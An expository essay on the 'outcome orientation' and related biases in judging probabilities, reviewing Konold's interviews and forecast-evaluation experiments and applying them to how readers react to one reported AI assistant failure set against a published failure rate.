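# Outcome orientation and how people read a single AI failure against a stated failure rate

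## What the outcome orientation is, and what a stated failure rate says

The outcome orientation is the habit of reading a probability as a yes-or-no prediction about one occasion and judging it by what happens on that occasion. Someone with this habit hears "70% chance of rain" as "it will rain tomorrow" and thinks the forecaster was wrong if it stays dry. Konold (1983) described the habit in a psychology dissertation, *Conceptions of probability*, and called it the "outcome approach". It matters for artificial intelligence because developers now publish failure rates for systems that millions of people use, and people tend to see those rates alongside one bad case.

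Suppose an AI assistant's developer states a rate of one serious failure per million conversations, and the assistant holds 50 million conversations a week. That rate would mean an average of about 50 serious failures a week, or 2,600 a year. In one of them, the assistant tells a man he can safely double his heart medication. He ends up in hospital, and a newspaper runs the story, giving the stated failure rate in the fourth paragraph.

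The story is consistent with the stated rate, though many readers will feel that the two contradict each other. If the rate is exactly right and failures are independent, the weekly count will mostly fall between 36 and 64, and the chance of a week with no failures is e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²². Real failures probably cluster, for instance after a bad update, which would widen the spread. A week with no failures would be much stronger evidence against the stated rate than this story is.

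### Rate, exposure and reference class

A stated failure rate is a developer's or evaluator's published figure for failures per unit of exposure. Exposure, the denominator, is the number of uses, conversations or miles in which a failure could have happened. Here it is 50 million conversations a week, and a news story about one hospital patient will often leave that number out.

The story describes an incident, meaning one reported occasion on which an AI system did harm or acted as it should not have. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an incident more narrowly, as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly have led to such harm a "hazard". Under that definition, the conversation is an incident because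 the man ended up in hospital, but the same advice would be a hazard if the person who received it had ignored it. The wider sense is more useful for studying how people react to AI failures, because a near miss can make as vivid a story as an injury.

The developer's "one in a million" is a frequency over a reference class, the set of comparable cases used to calculate a rate. The developer claims that, over enough conversations of the same kind, about one in a million will contain a serious failure. The developer has not guaranteed that any particular conversation will go well, including the one with the man with the heart condition.

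People often have to guess the reference class, the set of cases a percentage refers to. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, explain that meteorologists use this phrase to mean that at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 out of 10 cases when conditions are like today's. The forecast doesn't mention those conditions, so listeners may think it means rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the region. The paper also describes a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

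An AI failure rate can be misread in the same way. Suppose 10 million people account for the 50 million weekly conversations, five each. The failure rate is one in a million per conversation, which is about one in 3,800 per person per year if the failures are spread evenly. Both figures are for the same assistant, though few people would find them equally comforting.

Developers count over different classes. OpenAI counts some kinds of misbehavior per 100,000 turns, a turn being one exchange within a conversation. Anthropic counted by conversation when it looked for signs that its assistant, Claude, might be undermining users' judgment. It used automated classifiers to rate about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The classifiers found severe potential for "reality distortion", as when the assistant confirms a delusion, in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, and severe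 potential for "action distortion", where the assistant's advice or drafting may lead people to act against their own values, in about 1 in 6,000. Anthropic measured the potential for harm and could not confirm that harm occurred.

In the same data, the share of conversations that the classifiers flagged for any of these patterns ranged from near zero for software development to about 9.5% for relationships and lifestyle. The published average is therefore a poor description of both a user who only asks about code and a user in the middle of a divorce.

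A third way of counting is by user and week. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, from October 2025, describes conversations that raise concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as extremely rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts these rates to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, based on roughly 800 million weekly users. These figures count people in distress and don't measure how often the chatbot failed them. But they show that "extremely rare" and "more than a million people a week" can both be fair descriptions of the same estimate.

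### The 70% forecast

On a frequency reading, a forecaster who says "70%" on ten days and sees rain on seven has done perfectly. A 70% forecast allows for the three dry days, so one dry day is very weak evidence about the forecaster. Konold, who interviewed undergraduates, found that some people instead try to predict the single day. They turn the percentage into a decision about whether it will rain that day, and afterwards they judge the decision right or wrong. They also tend to explain the result by causes (a front moved, the forecaster misread the pressure), where a statistician would attribute it to chance.

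People with an outcome orientation convert percentages into decisions on a rough scale, where 100% means "yes", 0% means "no" and 50% means "I don't know". They read other numbers as whichever of these seems nearest, so 70% becomes "yes, though I could be wrong". Konold's weather problem did not involve anything like one in a million, but a failure rate that low is so close to 0% that they would take it to mean the assistant will not fail. A single failure would then contradict what they understood the rate to mean.

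The best yes-or-no answer, though, depends on whether the reader is thinking of a single question or a week of use. For a person about to type a question, "it won't fail" is a good working answer, right 999,999 times in a million. A newspaper reader is more likely to be wondering whether the assistant fails at all, and over a week the probability of that is very close to 100%. If the developer had said "there will almost certainly be serious failures next week", an outcome-oriented reader would have taken that as a "yes", and the hospital story would then have proved the developer right. This is a deduction from Konold's account, not an experimental finding, but if it holds, part of the apparent contradiction comes from the unit in which the developer chose to state the rate.

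Weather also differs from AI in which outcomes people see. Over a year, everyone in a town sees both the dry days and the wet ones. Newspapers report an AI conversation because it went wrong, so their readers don't see the other 49,999,950 or so conversations that week.

Konold (1989), in *Informal conceptions of probability*, calls the parts of the outcome orientation logically consistent and reasonable in everyday decision-making. Most uncertain situations that people face will never recur in quite the same form, and many require a yes-or-no decision. For example, a juror who is 70% sure that a defendant is guilty must still vote guilty or not guilty.

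### Outcome bias, hindsight bias and availability

Psychologists have described several other ways one bad result can affect a judgment. These are easy to confuse with the outcome orientation, but they differ in what the person is judging. An outcome-oriented reader of the hospital story judges the stated failure rate and says, "They told us it wouldn't happen, and it did."

Another reader judges the decision itself, saying, "They should never have released it." This judgment shows outcome bias if the reader would have approved of the same release, on the same information, had the man come to no harm. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked students to rate a physician's decision to perform a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients. The students knew the risk but still rated the decision lower when the patient died, although the death changed neither the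 odds nor what the physician could have known.

Baron and Hershey don't always count this as an error. If the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is fair evidence about it, especially when decision-makers have a motive to mislead. An AI developer knows a great deal about its own tests that the public doesn't, and has commercial reasons to present them favorably. A reader who thinks worse of the release after the hospital story may therefore be making a sensible guess about what the developer knew. The reaction shows bias only if that guess can be ruled out as the explanation.

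Hindsight bias concerns the past probability. Someone showing it might say, "That was bound to happen. The real chance can never have been one in a million." In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), students read short accounts of little-known events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. Students who learned an outcome thought it had been more probable than students who read the same account without learning the outcome. The effect was larger for less likely outcomes, which could matter for rare AI failures, but the least likely outcome in the study started at about 6%, far above one in a million. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed replications of the finding and one successful one.

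A reader can also judge the assistant without considering the stated rate. "Chatbots hand out dangerous medical advice all the time" is an estimate of frequency, and it may be based only on how easily the reader can recall examples. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, called this the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes an example easy to recall. Most of the people they asked thought that K is more often the first letter of a word than the third, because words are easier to search for by their first letter. In a typical text, K is the third letter about twice as often as the first. News coverage could similarly distort readers' estimates of how often AI fails, by giving them examples of failures without showing how many uses those failures came from.

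The outcome orientation and hindsight bias are the hardest pair to separate, because both can lead a reader to say "the number was wrong". One way to tell them apart is to ask the reader what the chance of failure really was. A reader with hindsight bias will give a figure higher than one in a million, while an outcome-oriented reader may not see the point of the question, because they never treated the number as a frequency. A report that "60% of readers rejected the developer's figure" could not show which of the two caused the rejections, or whether some of those readers had reasonably revised their estimate.

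### From a wrong rate to an unsafe model

A reader who goes from the hospital story to "that model isn't safe" has often judged both that the stated rate is wrong and that the model is unsafe, but neither judgment follows from the other. The stated rate could be right and the model still unfit for release, if 50 serious failures a week is more than anyone should accept. Or the developer's rate could be badly wrong, with a true rate of three in a million, and the model could still have done less harm than whatever its users would otherwise have consulted.

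The two judgments also call for different evidence. Showing that the rate is wrong requires counting failures over a known amount of use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) does roughly this, forecasting how often a model will misbehave and then comparing the forecasts with rates in actual use. Showing that the model is unsafe requires knowing how bad the failures are, whom they hit, what the alternatives are like, and how much harm is tolerable for the benefit, which counting conversations can't determine.

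The outcome orientation readily explains why people call the rate wrong, but it is much less clear whether it explains why they call the model unsafe. When rain is forecast and the day stays dry, people blame the forecaster, not the weather. If the analogy holds strictly, readers of the hospital story should distrust the developer's figure, and perhaps the developer, rather than the model. They might not go even that far, since one of Konold's students called a forecaster inaccurate but still meant to keep listening.

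The search for causes, which is part of Konold's account, could lead a reader from a single failure to the conclusion that the model is unsafe. Someone who asks what made the assistant give that advice will probably decide that it has a flaw, which is presumably still there in everyone else's conversations. This is a reasonable guess about software, since the conditions that produced an error once may well produce it again. But the model then seems unsafe because the reader believes it has a flaw, and a reader could believe that while fully understanding the stated rate.

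## Interviews: how people judge a probability by one result

The evidence for the outcome orientation starts with Konold's dissertation, for which he interviewed 17 undergraduates at the University of Massachusetts, most of them psychology majors. He stopped one interview because the student seemed distressed, and analyzed the other 16. Each student spent about an hour talking through several problems aloud on videotape. Earlier researchers had mostly handed out questionnaires and compared people's numbers with the correct ones. They could tell from this that someone gave a wrong probability, but not whether the person had estimated it badly or was answering a different question.

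The dissertation reports on three of the problems. One was about a weather forecast. Another used a real bone with six uneven surfaces, lettered A to F, and students had to say which surface would most likely land facing up. The third was about a man whose son wrecked the family car and was seriously injured. The man then nearly lost his job for arriving late, got food poisoning in the afternoon and heard in the evening that his father had died. Konold asked the students how they would explain all of this happening on one day.

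### One dry day after a 70% forecast

Six of the 16 students said that a forecast of a 70% chance of rain must have been wrong if the next day was dry. Two suggested that the forecast was right when it was made but the weather then changed. One student gave roughly the answer a statistician would, that a 30% chance of no rain is not tiny.

Only a minority called the forecast wrong on that question. More students showed signs of the outcome orientation when Konold described a longer record, in which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on ten days and it rains on seven of them. Three students thought the forecasts matched the record perfectly, while nine thought the forecaster was only "pretty accurate". Konold asked eight of those nine what the forecaster should have said on the three dry days, and all eight wanted a lower number, usually below 50%, so they were counting seven forecasts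 as right and three as wrong.

One student said that with a perfectly accurate forecaster, it would have rained on all ten days. If each day had an independent 70% chance of rain, that would happen less than 3% of the time, so an ideal forecaster would almost always fail this test. The students who saw seven wet days as a perfect match gave the forecaster a little too much credit. An ideal forecaster would get exactly seven wet days only about 27% of the time, and ten days are far too few to tell a true 70% chance from a true 60%.

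Students nearly always expressed the focus on a single occasion and the wish for a yes or a no in the same sentence, so Konold couldn't study the two separately, but he saw a logical connection between them. An average needs a series, so someone who is thinking only about Tuesday can only say that it will rain or that it won't. One student went back and forth on whether to judge the forecaster by the series or by each day, and never settled it. He thought the forecaster was about right, since 30% of the days were dry, but then objected that the forecaster had predicted each day and not a ten-day span.

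The rough scale from "no" through "I don't know" to "yes" also comes from these interviews. One student said that 70% was close to 100 and compared it to a C in school. Another said that a forecaster who gave a 50/50 chance wouldn't really know what he was talking about. Read as a frequency, a 50% forecast is as definite as any other, since rain should follow it about half the time. But one student argued that a 50% forecaster would be equally accurate after ten wet days, ten dry days or five of each, which follows if 50% means "I don't know", since no result could then prove the forecast wrong.

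Not every misreading came from the outcome orientation. One student, who otherwise reasoned much like a statistician, thought "70%" meant rain over 70% of the broadcast area. This is one of the confusions about reference class that Gigerenzer and colleagues describe.

### Causes in place of chance

Interviewees also looked for causes in the weather problem. Three of the 16 took the 70% as a measure of what causes rain, and one of them wondered whether it meant 70% humidity. If the number measures causes, a dry day means that someone measured them badly or that they changed overnight.

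The bone problem shows this more clearly, because students could have answered it by rolling the bone many times. After one roll, nine of them said that their guess had been right or wrong, although two of them added that one roll didn't prove much. Five doubted that more rolls would help. Konold then showed the students the results of 1,000 rolls, in which D came up 375 times, B 279, C 244, E 52, A 50 and F never. Most students used these results, but three ignored them when predicting the next ten rolls. One of the three still favored C because its shape looked stable. Eight students attributed differences between rolls to how someone had thrown the bone.

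Konold suggests that students distrust past rolls because the bone's shape makes it land the way it does, while the earlier rolls are only results of that shape. A student who wants to know what will happen next may therefore prefer to study the bone rather than the record. There is some sense in this, and an engineer might do the same, but it is a mistake to think that 1,000 rolls are little help in predicting the next ten.

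The story of the man's terrible day is the closest of the three problems to an AI incident, because it describes a rare, harmful event that people would retell for being so unusual. The students were quite willing to accept chance as an explanation here. Eight attributed the events to it, and another five offered it as one possibility. One student argued that if something has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each day, it will probably happen to a person who lives 1,000 days. The probability is about 63%. A developer would need readers to follow the same argument when one of 50 million conversations goes badly.

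Other students suggested bad luck, God or a chain of events. One rearranged the story so that the father died of a heart attack on hearing about the crash. So the interviews don't show that people always demand a cause for a rare disaster. But nobody had given the man a probability beforehand, and his day wasn't a product that a company had sold him. Readers may be less willing to accept chance as an explanation when there is a product to blame.

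### The second interviews

A researcher who looks for a pattern in transcripts can easily find one, so Konold scored each student's outcome orientation from the first interview and predicted how high scorers would answer four new problems. Twelve of the 16 students came back about five months later to answer them. Konold and a graduate student who didn't know the predictions rated the new answers independently.

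| New problem | What high scorers should do more often | Correlation with first score |
|---|---|---|
| Was the cab in a hit-and-run blue or green? | Decide on the color and attach a number loosely, if at all | 0.61 |
| The bone again, with a choice of information | Ask about its physical features before past rolls | 0.79 |
| A die with five black sides and one white | Expect six blacks in six rolls | 0.57 |
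| Imitating the bone by drawing lettered stones from a can | Deny that the draws could match the rolls | 0.61 |

All four predictions held. Konold gives more weight to the die and the stones, because for those he had to predict kinds of answers he hadn't seen before. With only 12 students, the correlations are imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the die runs from about zero to 0.86, and the interval for the second bone problem runs from 0.39 to 0.94. The results support a link between the first and second interviews but leave its strength very uncertain.

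In the cab problem, a witness who identifies colors correctly 80% of the time says the cab was blue, in a city where 85% of the cabs are green. Combining the two figures gives about a 41% chance that it was blue. The most common answer was 80%, which ignores how many cabs of each color there are. One student said those numbers didn't matter because the question was about one particular cab. A reader of the hospital story could dismiss the other 50 million conversations in the same way.

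The painted die is the most useful of the four for thinking about failure rates. In six rolls, five blacks and one white is more likely (40%) than six blacks (33%), but seven of the 12 students chose six blacks. One of them explained that each roll was separate, so the dominant color would come up each time. He later changed his mind, but his first answer shows how the mistake works. Black is the best guess for any single roll, and he made that guess six times, so he predicted that white would never appear even though he knew one side was white.

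### Whether people read probabilities in one consistent way

The evidence doesn't neatly divide people into those who have an outcome orientation and those who don't. In his 1989 article, Konold uses the outcome orientation to explain the answers of only some of the 16 students. Even in the first interviews, judging the weather forecast by one result was only weakly correlated with judging the bone by one roll. The correlation was 0.42, which could be coincidence with 16 people.

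Later research found that people can switch between ways of reasoning within a single problem. Konold, Pollatsek and colleagues (1993), in *Inconsistencies in Students' Reasoning about Probability*, asked students which of four sequences of heads and tails was most likely to come from five flips of a fair coin. All four are equally likely, and 72% of the students said so. When the students were then asked which sequence was least likely, only 38% said that all four were equally likely. About half of those who had answered the first question correctly picked one sequence as the least likely.

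Konold and colleagues suggest that some students took "most likely" as a request to predict what would happen. These students answered "equally likely" to mean that anything could happen, so there was no basis for a prediction. People don't normally predict what is least likely to happen, so the second question pushed the students into a different way of thinking, and they picked a sequence that didn't look random enough. There is little direct evidence for this, since only three students in the written study gave revealing reasons. The same study included interviews with 20 other undergraduates. Fourteen of them answered the first question correctly, but four of those then changed their answer. Seven of the 14 gave reasons such as "you can't really predict it".

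One of the 20 interviewees was asked for the probability of one exact sequence of five coin flips, which is 1 in 32. She said 50%, because she thought of a coin flip as a yes-or-no matter and the sequence was possible. She then gave a messier-looking sequence 65–70%. Her answers complicate any prediction about how people read rare failures, since a reader who thinks like this might take "one in a million" to mean that the failure can happen.

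The outcome orientation later became one of eight misconceptions measured by the Statistical Reasoning Assessment, a 20-question test. For *Puzzles in Statistical Reasoning* (2006), Tempelaar, Gijselaers and Schim van der Loeff gave the test to about 2,000 economics and business students in Maastricht. They note that earlier studies found only weak correlations between its questions, which again suggests that people don't reason about chance in one consistent way. They also say that students who can calculate probabilities in an exam often go back to their old misconceptions outside it.

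Konold's students weren't unusual in finding the bone difficult. For *Preservice Elementary Teachers and the Fundamentals of Probability*, Dollard interviewed 24 trainee teachers and found that many misunderstood what a probability means for an irregularly shaped object. But that is a small group, all in education, and neither Konold nor Dollard asked about harm from a product.

For anyone surveying reactions to AI failures, the fact that people switch between ways of reasoning matters more than the exact number who are outcome-oriented. A reader could call a developer's stated failure rate wrong after one incident, then use the same rate to give a sensible estimate when asked how many failures to expect next year. A survey that asked only whether the stated rate was wrong would make that reader look more outcome-oriented than they are.

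### What this implies for AI failures

Nobody in these interviews discussed an AI system, so any prediction about AI failures is an inference. Applying the results to a failure rate of one in a million is also a long extrapolation from the probabilities in the interviews. The lowest probability that Konold stated outright in the weather problem was 25%, for a person's chance of dying before 40, and the white side of the die had one chance in six.

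If the outcome orientation does extend that far, people will take the stated rate to mean "it will not happen". The painted die problem suggests that they will also extend that answer from a single conversation to a whole week of use, where it is false. They would then expect no serious failures at all. A journalist covering the product launch might report the rate as a promise of safety, and a policymaker who understood it the same way would see little need to require incident reports or to plan for people who get hurt.

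When the man with the heart condition ends up in hospital, people who judge a probability by one result decide that the stated rate was wrong. The reader feels misled. The journalist can present the incident as contradicting the company's figure without finding out how many conversations took place. The policymaker may call in the developer to explain why it made a false statement, even though the statement may have been true. Others might say that the rate was right when published but has since gone out of date, like the two students who thought the weather had changed. That could well be correct for software that developers keep updating.

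A quiet period should have the opposite effect and make the rate seem "right". If months pass without a story, the reader concludes that the company was telling the truth, and the policymaker may drop a planned reporting rule. But silence doesn't confirm the rate. If the rate is correct, about 200 serious failures went unreported each month, and if there really were no failures, the rate is far too high.

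Outcome-oriented people are also likely to care more about what caused this failure than about how often such failures happen. Readers will ask what the man typed. A journalist will look for an engineer who can explain the answer he got, and a policymaker will ask for an investigation and a fix. These requests are useful. Konold points out that knowing a cause can give people control over events, and leaves open whether causal explanations or frequencies lead to better predictions in everyday life. But people may accept an explanation in place of a failure rate. A developer can fix the fault behind one incident while the overall failure rate stays the same or rises, and people would only find this out by counting failures over a known amount of use.

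This habit may also affect medicine. *Outcome orientation* (2016), an article in *Perspectives in Biology and Medicine*, argues that people who have it prefer a causal story about each patient to generalizing from similar patients. The article says this preference weakens support for randomized controlled trials, which compare outcomes across groups, and strengthens support for approaches that look for mechanisms. It also suggests that talk of "personalized medicine" can encourage the habit by implying that a patient's measurable traits determine the result, when chance also plays a part. The AI equivalent would be a regulator who is more impressed by a detailed explanation of one bad answer than by a test of 100,000 answers. However, the article's argument is about incentives and rhetoric, and it doesn't establish how many doctors or regulators think this way.

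To an outcome-oriented reader, a failure rate of one in a million sounds like a "no", and the first failure contradicts it. A notice that an assistant "can make mistakes" is more like a 50% forecast, because it gives no yes or no for an incident to contradict. If many readers are outcome-oriented, a developer who counts its failures carefully and publishes the rate may therefore look less honest after an incident than one who published only a vague warning, even though the rate is more informative.

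### Calling the forecaster wrong and still listening

These predictions concern whether people believe the stated rate. The weather interviews give some reason to doubt that people who disbelieve it will also think the model unsafe. Three of the students thought the forecast had been wrong but came to different conclusions about the forecaster. The student who called the forecaster inaccurate but meant to keep listening said that everyone is entitled to a mistake. Another said he would remember the miss the next time the forecaster predicted rain. A third said she didn't believe much of what forecasters say anyway, because it isn't always true.

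When a failure comes to light, someone who treats one in a million as a frequency can revise it, perhaps only slightly. Under the outcome orientation, a person who heard "it will not happen" can say that the statement was false, but has no frequency to revise and so can't tell from this whether the next conversation is riskier than they had thought. Hindsight bias gives them a more direct reason to call the model unsafe. Across ten experiments with 2,043 people, Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, found that people judged harm to have been more probable when it had happened. A reader who now thinks the chance of failure was high all along has an obvious reason to avoid the assistant.

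Lost trust could also lead people to call the model unsafe, because an AI developer builds the assistant as well as stating how often it fails, while a weather forecaster only predicts the weather. People can see the weather for themselves, but a reader who stops trusting the developer usually has no independent way to check the assistant, and may decide not to use it until someone else has tested it. That reader has lost a reason to believe the failure rate is low, but hasn't found evidence that it is higher.

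The search for causes leads to the same judgment only if readers blame the assistant, and they might not. In the bone problem, students who wanted to explain a roll could point to the shape of the bone or to the way someone threw it. Similarly, if readers of the hospital story think the man worded his question badly or left out his heart condition, they may call the stated rate wrong and still use the assistant themselves. Konold's account implies that people will look for a cause, but it doesn't predict which one they will choose or imply that they will extend the blame to other companies' assistants, a pattern known as algorithmic transference.

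## Experiments on forecasts and decisions judged after the outcome

Konold's interviews suggest that some people judge a probability by one result, but he talked to only 16 students. Later researchers ran experiments with hundreds of people, where they could keep the forecast the same and change only the outcome. These experiments, which involve floods, elections, surgery and rain, support the interviews' finding that people sort forecasts into right and wrong even when the forecast openly allows for misses. Whether people then think worse of whoever made the forecast or took the risk depends more on the details.

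### Missing a range that was meant to miss

In the closest test of the interviews, Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, showed 248 Americans, recruited online, flood predictions from two geologists. Geologist A predicted with 50% probability that floodwater would reach 4–7 km from a river. Geologist B predicted with 90% probability that it would reach 2–9 km. Participants then learned that the water had reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, depending on their group, and rated each prediction from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct).

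All four distances miss A's range and fall within B's or on its edge. A's prediction got an average rating of 3.17 and B's got 6.06. But the two predictions don't conflict, so the same geologist could have made both. If both percentages are exactly right, the water will miss A's range and land in B's 40% of the time. People would then rate A lower for a miss that A had said would happen half the time.

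The participants had noticed the percentages, since 87% of them said that B was the more certain geologist, but they didn't use the percentages when they rated who was correct. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the reason. In another experiment, 130 of the 170 Norwegian psychology students took a numeracy test, and those who scored well separated hits from misses even more sharply than the others.

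That experiment also showed how much the edges of a range matter. Some students read that a flood would reach 5–7 km, most likely 6, and others that it would reach 2–8 km, most likely 5. The water reached 8 km. The narrow forecast's best guess was closer, but students rated that forecast less correct than the wide one. Telling half of them that the narrow range was 70% likely and the wide one 90% likely made no clear difference.

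Teigen and colleagues accept that their question has no right answer. A person asked "How correct was the geologist?" may simply be reporting, correctly, that the water went outside the range, so a low rating doesn't prove that the person thinks the geologist is bad at geology. A further experiment with 180 students came closer to testing that. A hydrologist said that a lake would most likely rise by 20–60 cm, and students rated his expertise and how far they would trust his future forecasts. Their ratings were about the same whether the lake rose by 40, 50 or 60 cm, but clearly lower if it rose by 70 cm. The students therefore lost some trust in him after one miss of 10 cm, whereas Konold's student meant to keep listening. However, the hydrologist gave no percentage, so "most likely" was the only sign that his forecast could miss.

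The penalty disappeared when the forecaster said "can". Another 195 students completed the sentence "The water level can rise by … cm" for the same 20–60 cm range, and most wrote 60. They still thought the statement fairly accurate when the lake rose by 70 cm. This fits the earlier suggestion that, after an incident, a notice saying an assistant "can make mistakes" will keep more of its credibility than a published failure rate, although "can" here described the size of a flood, not how often something fails.

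A developer might be able to use this effect to its advantage. If the assistant with one serious failure per million conversations averages 50 a week, the developer could publish a range of 36 to 64 a week. People who judge a forecast by the edges of its range would call it correct in a week with 50 failures. They would call it wrong in about two weeks a year, even if the developer's stated rate were exactly right and failures were independent. No participant in these experiments judged a series of forecasts, which Teigen and colleagues think people may find easier to understand.

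### Preferring the forecast that picks the winner

Naborn and Bogard (2025) found a similar tendency with forecasts that have no range. Across fifteen studies, laypeople usually preferred a forecast that named the right winner to one that came closer to the final margin. In one study, 164 online participants read that one pundit had predicted a win for Smith by 9 points and another a win for Jones by 1. Smith won by 3. Participants preferred the first pundit, who was off by 6 points, to the second, who was off by 4, and the effect was medium-sized.

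Judging an election forecast by whether it picked the winner makes sense if only the winner matters. Naborn and Bogard tested whether people judge predictions this way because they care about who wins. Their study of 443 people used a game in which one fan had picked the right team but missed the margin by more than another fan. People's preference for the first fan shrank when the predictions were about the halftime score, where being ahead matters less. People seem to give most weight to the part of the result they care about.

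People care about whether a forecaster picked the winner, but that may be a poor guide to who will forecast well next time. Naborn and Bogard ran a simulated tournament with professional forecasts of American football games. Forecasters who had picked the winner were about 4% less likely to pick the next winner than forecasters who had come closer to the final margin. The difference is small and comes from one sport, so it doesn't show that closeness is a better guide everywhere.

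One of the fifteen studies tried to make the winner of an election depend on chance. Two weeks before the vote, the weather forecast gave a 60% chance of rain in the area where most supporters of one candidate, Winters, lived, and many of them would stay at home if it rained. One forecaster predicted that Winters would win by 9 points, and another predicted that his opponent, Lester, would win by 1. It stayed dry and Winters won by 2. Participants rated the first forecaster more highly, although he was off by 7 points and the second by only 3. Naborn and Bogard conclude that people give forecasters credit for picking the winner even when no skill could have produced the correct pick.

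That conclusion has a gap, because the study can't separate people who reward luck from people who believe they have seen skill. Participants apparently didn't learn whether either forecaster had taken the weather forecast into account. Someone could reasonably suppose that the first forecaster had looked at the clouds and predicted a dry day, or knew that Winters's supporters would turn out anyway, and so credit him with skill. That would be a guess about missing facts, and not a very good one, since rain would have hurt Winters and made the prediction of a 9-point win look even worse.

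The other studies only partly fill this gap. The Smith and Jones study shows the same preference with no weather in the story, so the preference doesn't depend on that confusing detail, but the study doesn't show that people would reward a winner they knew to be lucky. The football tournament shows that picking a winner can be weak evidence of skill, but it measures forecasters' records, not what people believe about the forecasters.

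*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 more studies with similar results. People cared a lot about whether a prediction was exactly right and much less about how far off a wrong prediction was. *People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds* (INFORMS, 2026), a summary from the journal's publisher, describes a sharp drop in satisfaction between a perfect prediction and a slightly wrong one, with much smaller drops as the error grew.

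Dietvorst explains the consequences with a random number generator that produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with an average of 3.2, a median of 4 and a most common result of 5. A forecaster should predict 4 to keep the average error small, or 5 to have the best chance of being exactly right. People in the studies tended to predict in the second way, much as the student did who expected six blacks from Konold's painted die.

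Both sets of studies use single numbers, such as a margin or a temperature, so they can't show how people read a probability. But they make it more plausible that people judge a forecast as a hit or a miss. If people do the same with AI failures, they may judge a forecast by whether it was right about anyone getting hurt. Suppose one developer forecasts no serious failures next month and has two, while another forecasts 20 and has 12. The first forecast was closer, but people might well call it the wrong one.

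### What "30%" counts

Some people who call a forecast wrong after a dry day have misread it, and their conclusion follows from that reading. In 2002 Gigerenzer and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means and offered three answers: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the last answer, which is the one meteorologists intend. In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens only a fifth to a third did, and the most common answer was rain for 30% of the time.

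A dry day contradicts a forecast of rain for 30% of the day, so someone who understands the forecast that way can call it wrong without being outcome-oriented.

How many people misread the forecast depends heavily on the answers offered. Gigerenzer and colleagues compare their results with a 1980 survey of 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, which used longer and more careful wording. Only 3% chose the "time" answer and 3% the "region" answer in that survey. The misreadings seem to have little effect on what people do. On average, those who chose the "days" answer said they would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain, compared with 54% for "time" and 51% for "region".

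The survey didn't ask anyone to judge a forecast after the event, so it bears only indirectly on the outcome orientation. It suggests that a forecast mentioning only tomorrow can lead people to think about the single case. Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend always saying what the percentage refers to. For the assistant, that might be "about one in every million conversations will contain a serious failure, which at present means about 50 a week".

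Journalists can remove the probability from a forecast before readers see it. An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer and colleagues that the country's media dislike uncertain predictions, and that journalists turn percentages into "it will rain" or "it will not rain". If a newspaper prints "it will rain" and the day is dry, a reader who calls the forecast wrong is right about the version the newspaper printed.

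### When a bad outcome is fair evidence

People who say that a developer should never have released an assistant are judging a decision. In five experiments, Baron and Hershey tested how much outcomes affect such judgments. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave the decision to perform a bypass operation with an 8% risk of death an average rating of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died.

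Each student rated both versions of each case, spaced apart in the list. They gave the successful version a higher rating in 44% of pairs, a lower one in 9% and the same one in 46%. Many remembered their earlier answers and repeated them, which probably made the effect look smaller. The sample was very small, but Aiyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people online in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). They changed the design so that participants no longer compared the two versions, and found the bias again.

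A doctor might know things about a patient that the story leaves out, so Baron and Hershey also used bets on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could have private information. The 40 students in that experiment still rated the choice to gamble more highly when it paid off. When Baron and Hershey asked eight people from the first experiment whether the outcome should count, seven said no, although all seven had shown the bias.

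In an experiment with playing cards, people trusted the worse decision-maker more. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let a classmate bet for them, with $20 for each red card. The classmate could draw from an ordinary deck or from a "mystery deck" with an unknown share of red cards. In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck, won, and then switched to the ordinary deck. This was slightly odd, because drawing a red card is some evidence that the mystery deck has many of them. In another version, the classmate switched after losing with the mystery deck, which made sense. Yet 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the winner decide, and one became less willing. For the loser, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

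Most of the 111 students didn't change their minds. Outcomes also had little effect on expectations about the future in an experiment where 29 students judged physicians who chose operations but didn't perform them. Students who said the outcome shouldn't matter rated a physician's future competence about three points higher after good outcomes, on a scale where 100 meant the best in the country. If people treat AI developers similarly, a bad outcome will make a release look worse but may only slightly lower expectations of the developer's next decision.

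All these experiments depend on the judge knowing everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey distinguish between what only the decision-maker knew, what only the judge knows (usually the outcome), and what both know. An outcome can't change how good a past decision was, but it can give the judge a clue about what the decision-maker knew. In their example, someone who knows only that a space shuttle was lost in an accident can reasonably start by suspecting a bad decision.

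Outsiders can reasonably become more suspicious of an AI developer after the hospital story, because its testers may have found that the assistant gives bad advice about heart medication, and its managers may have released it anyway.

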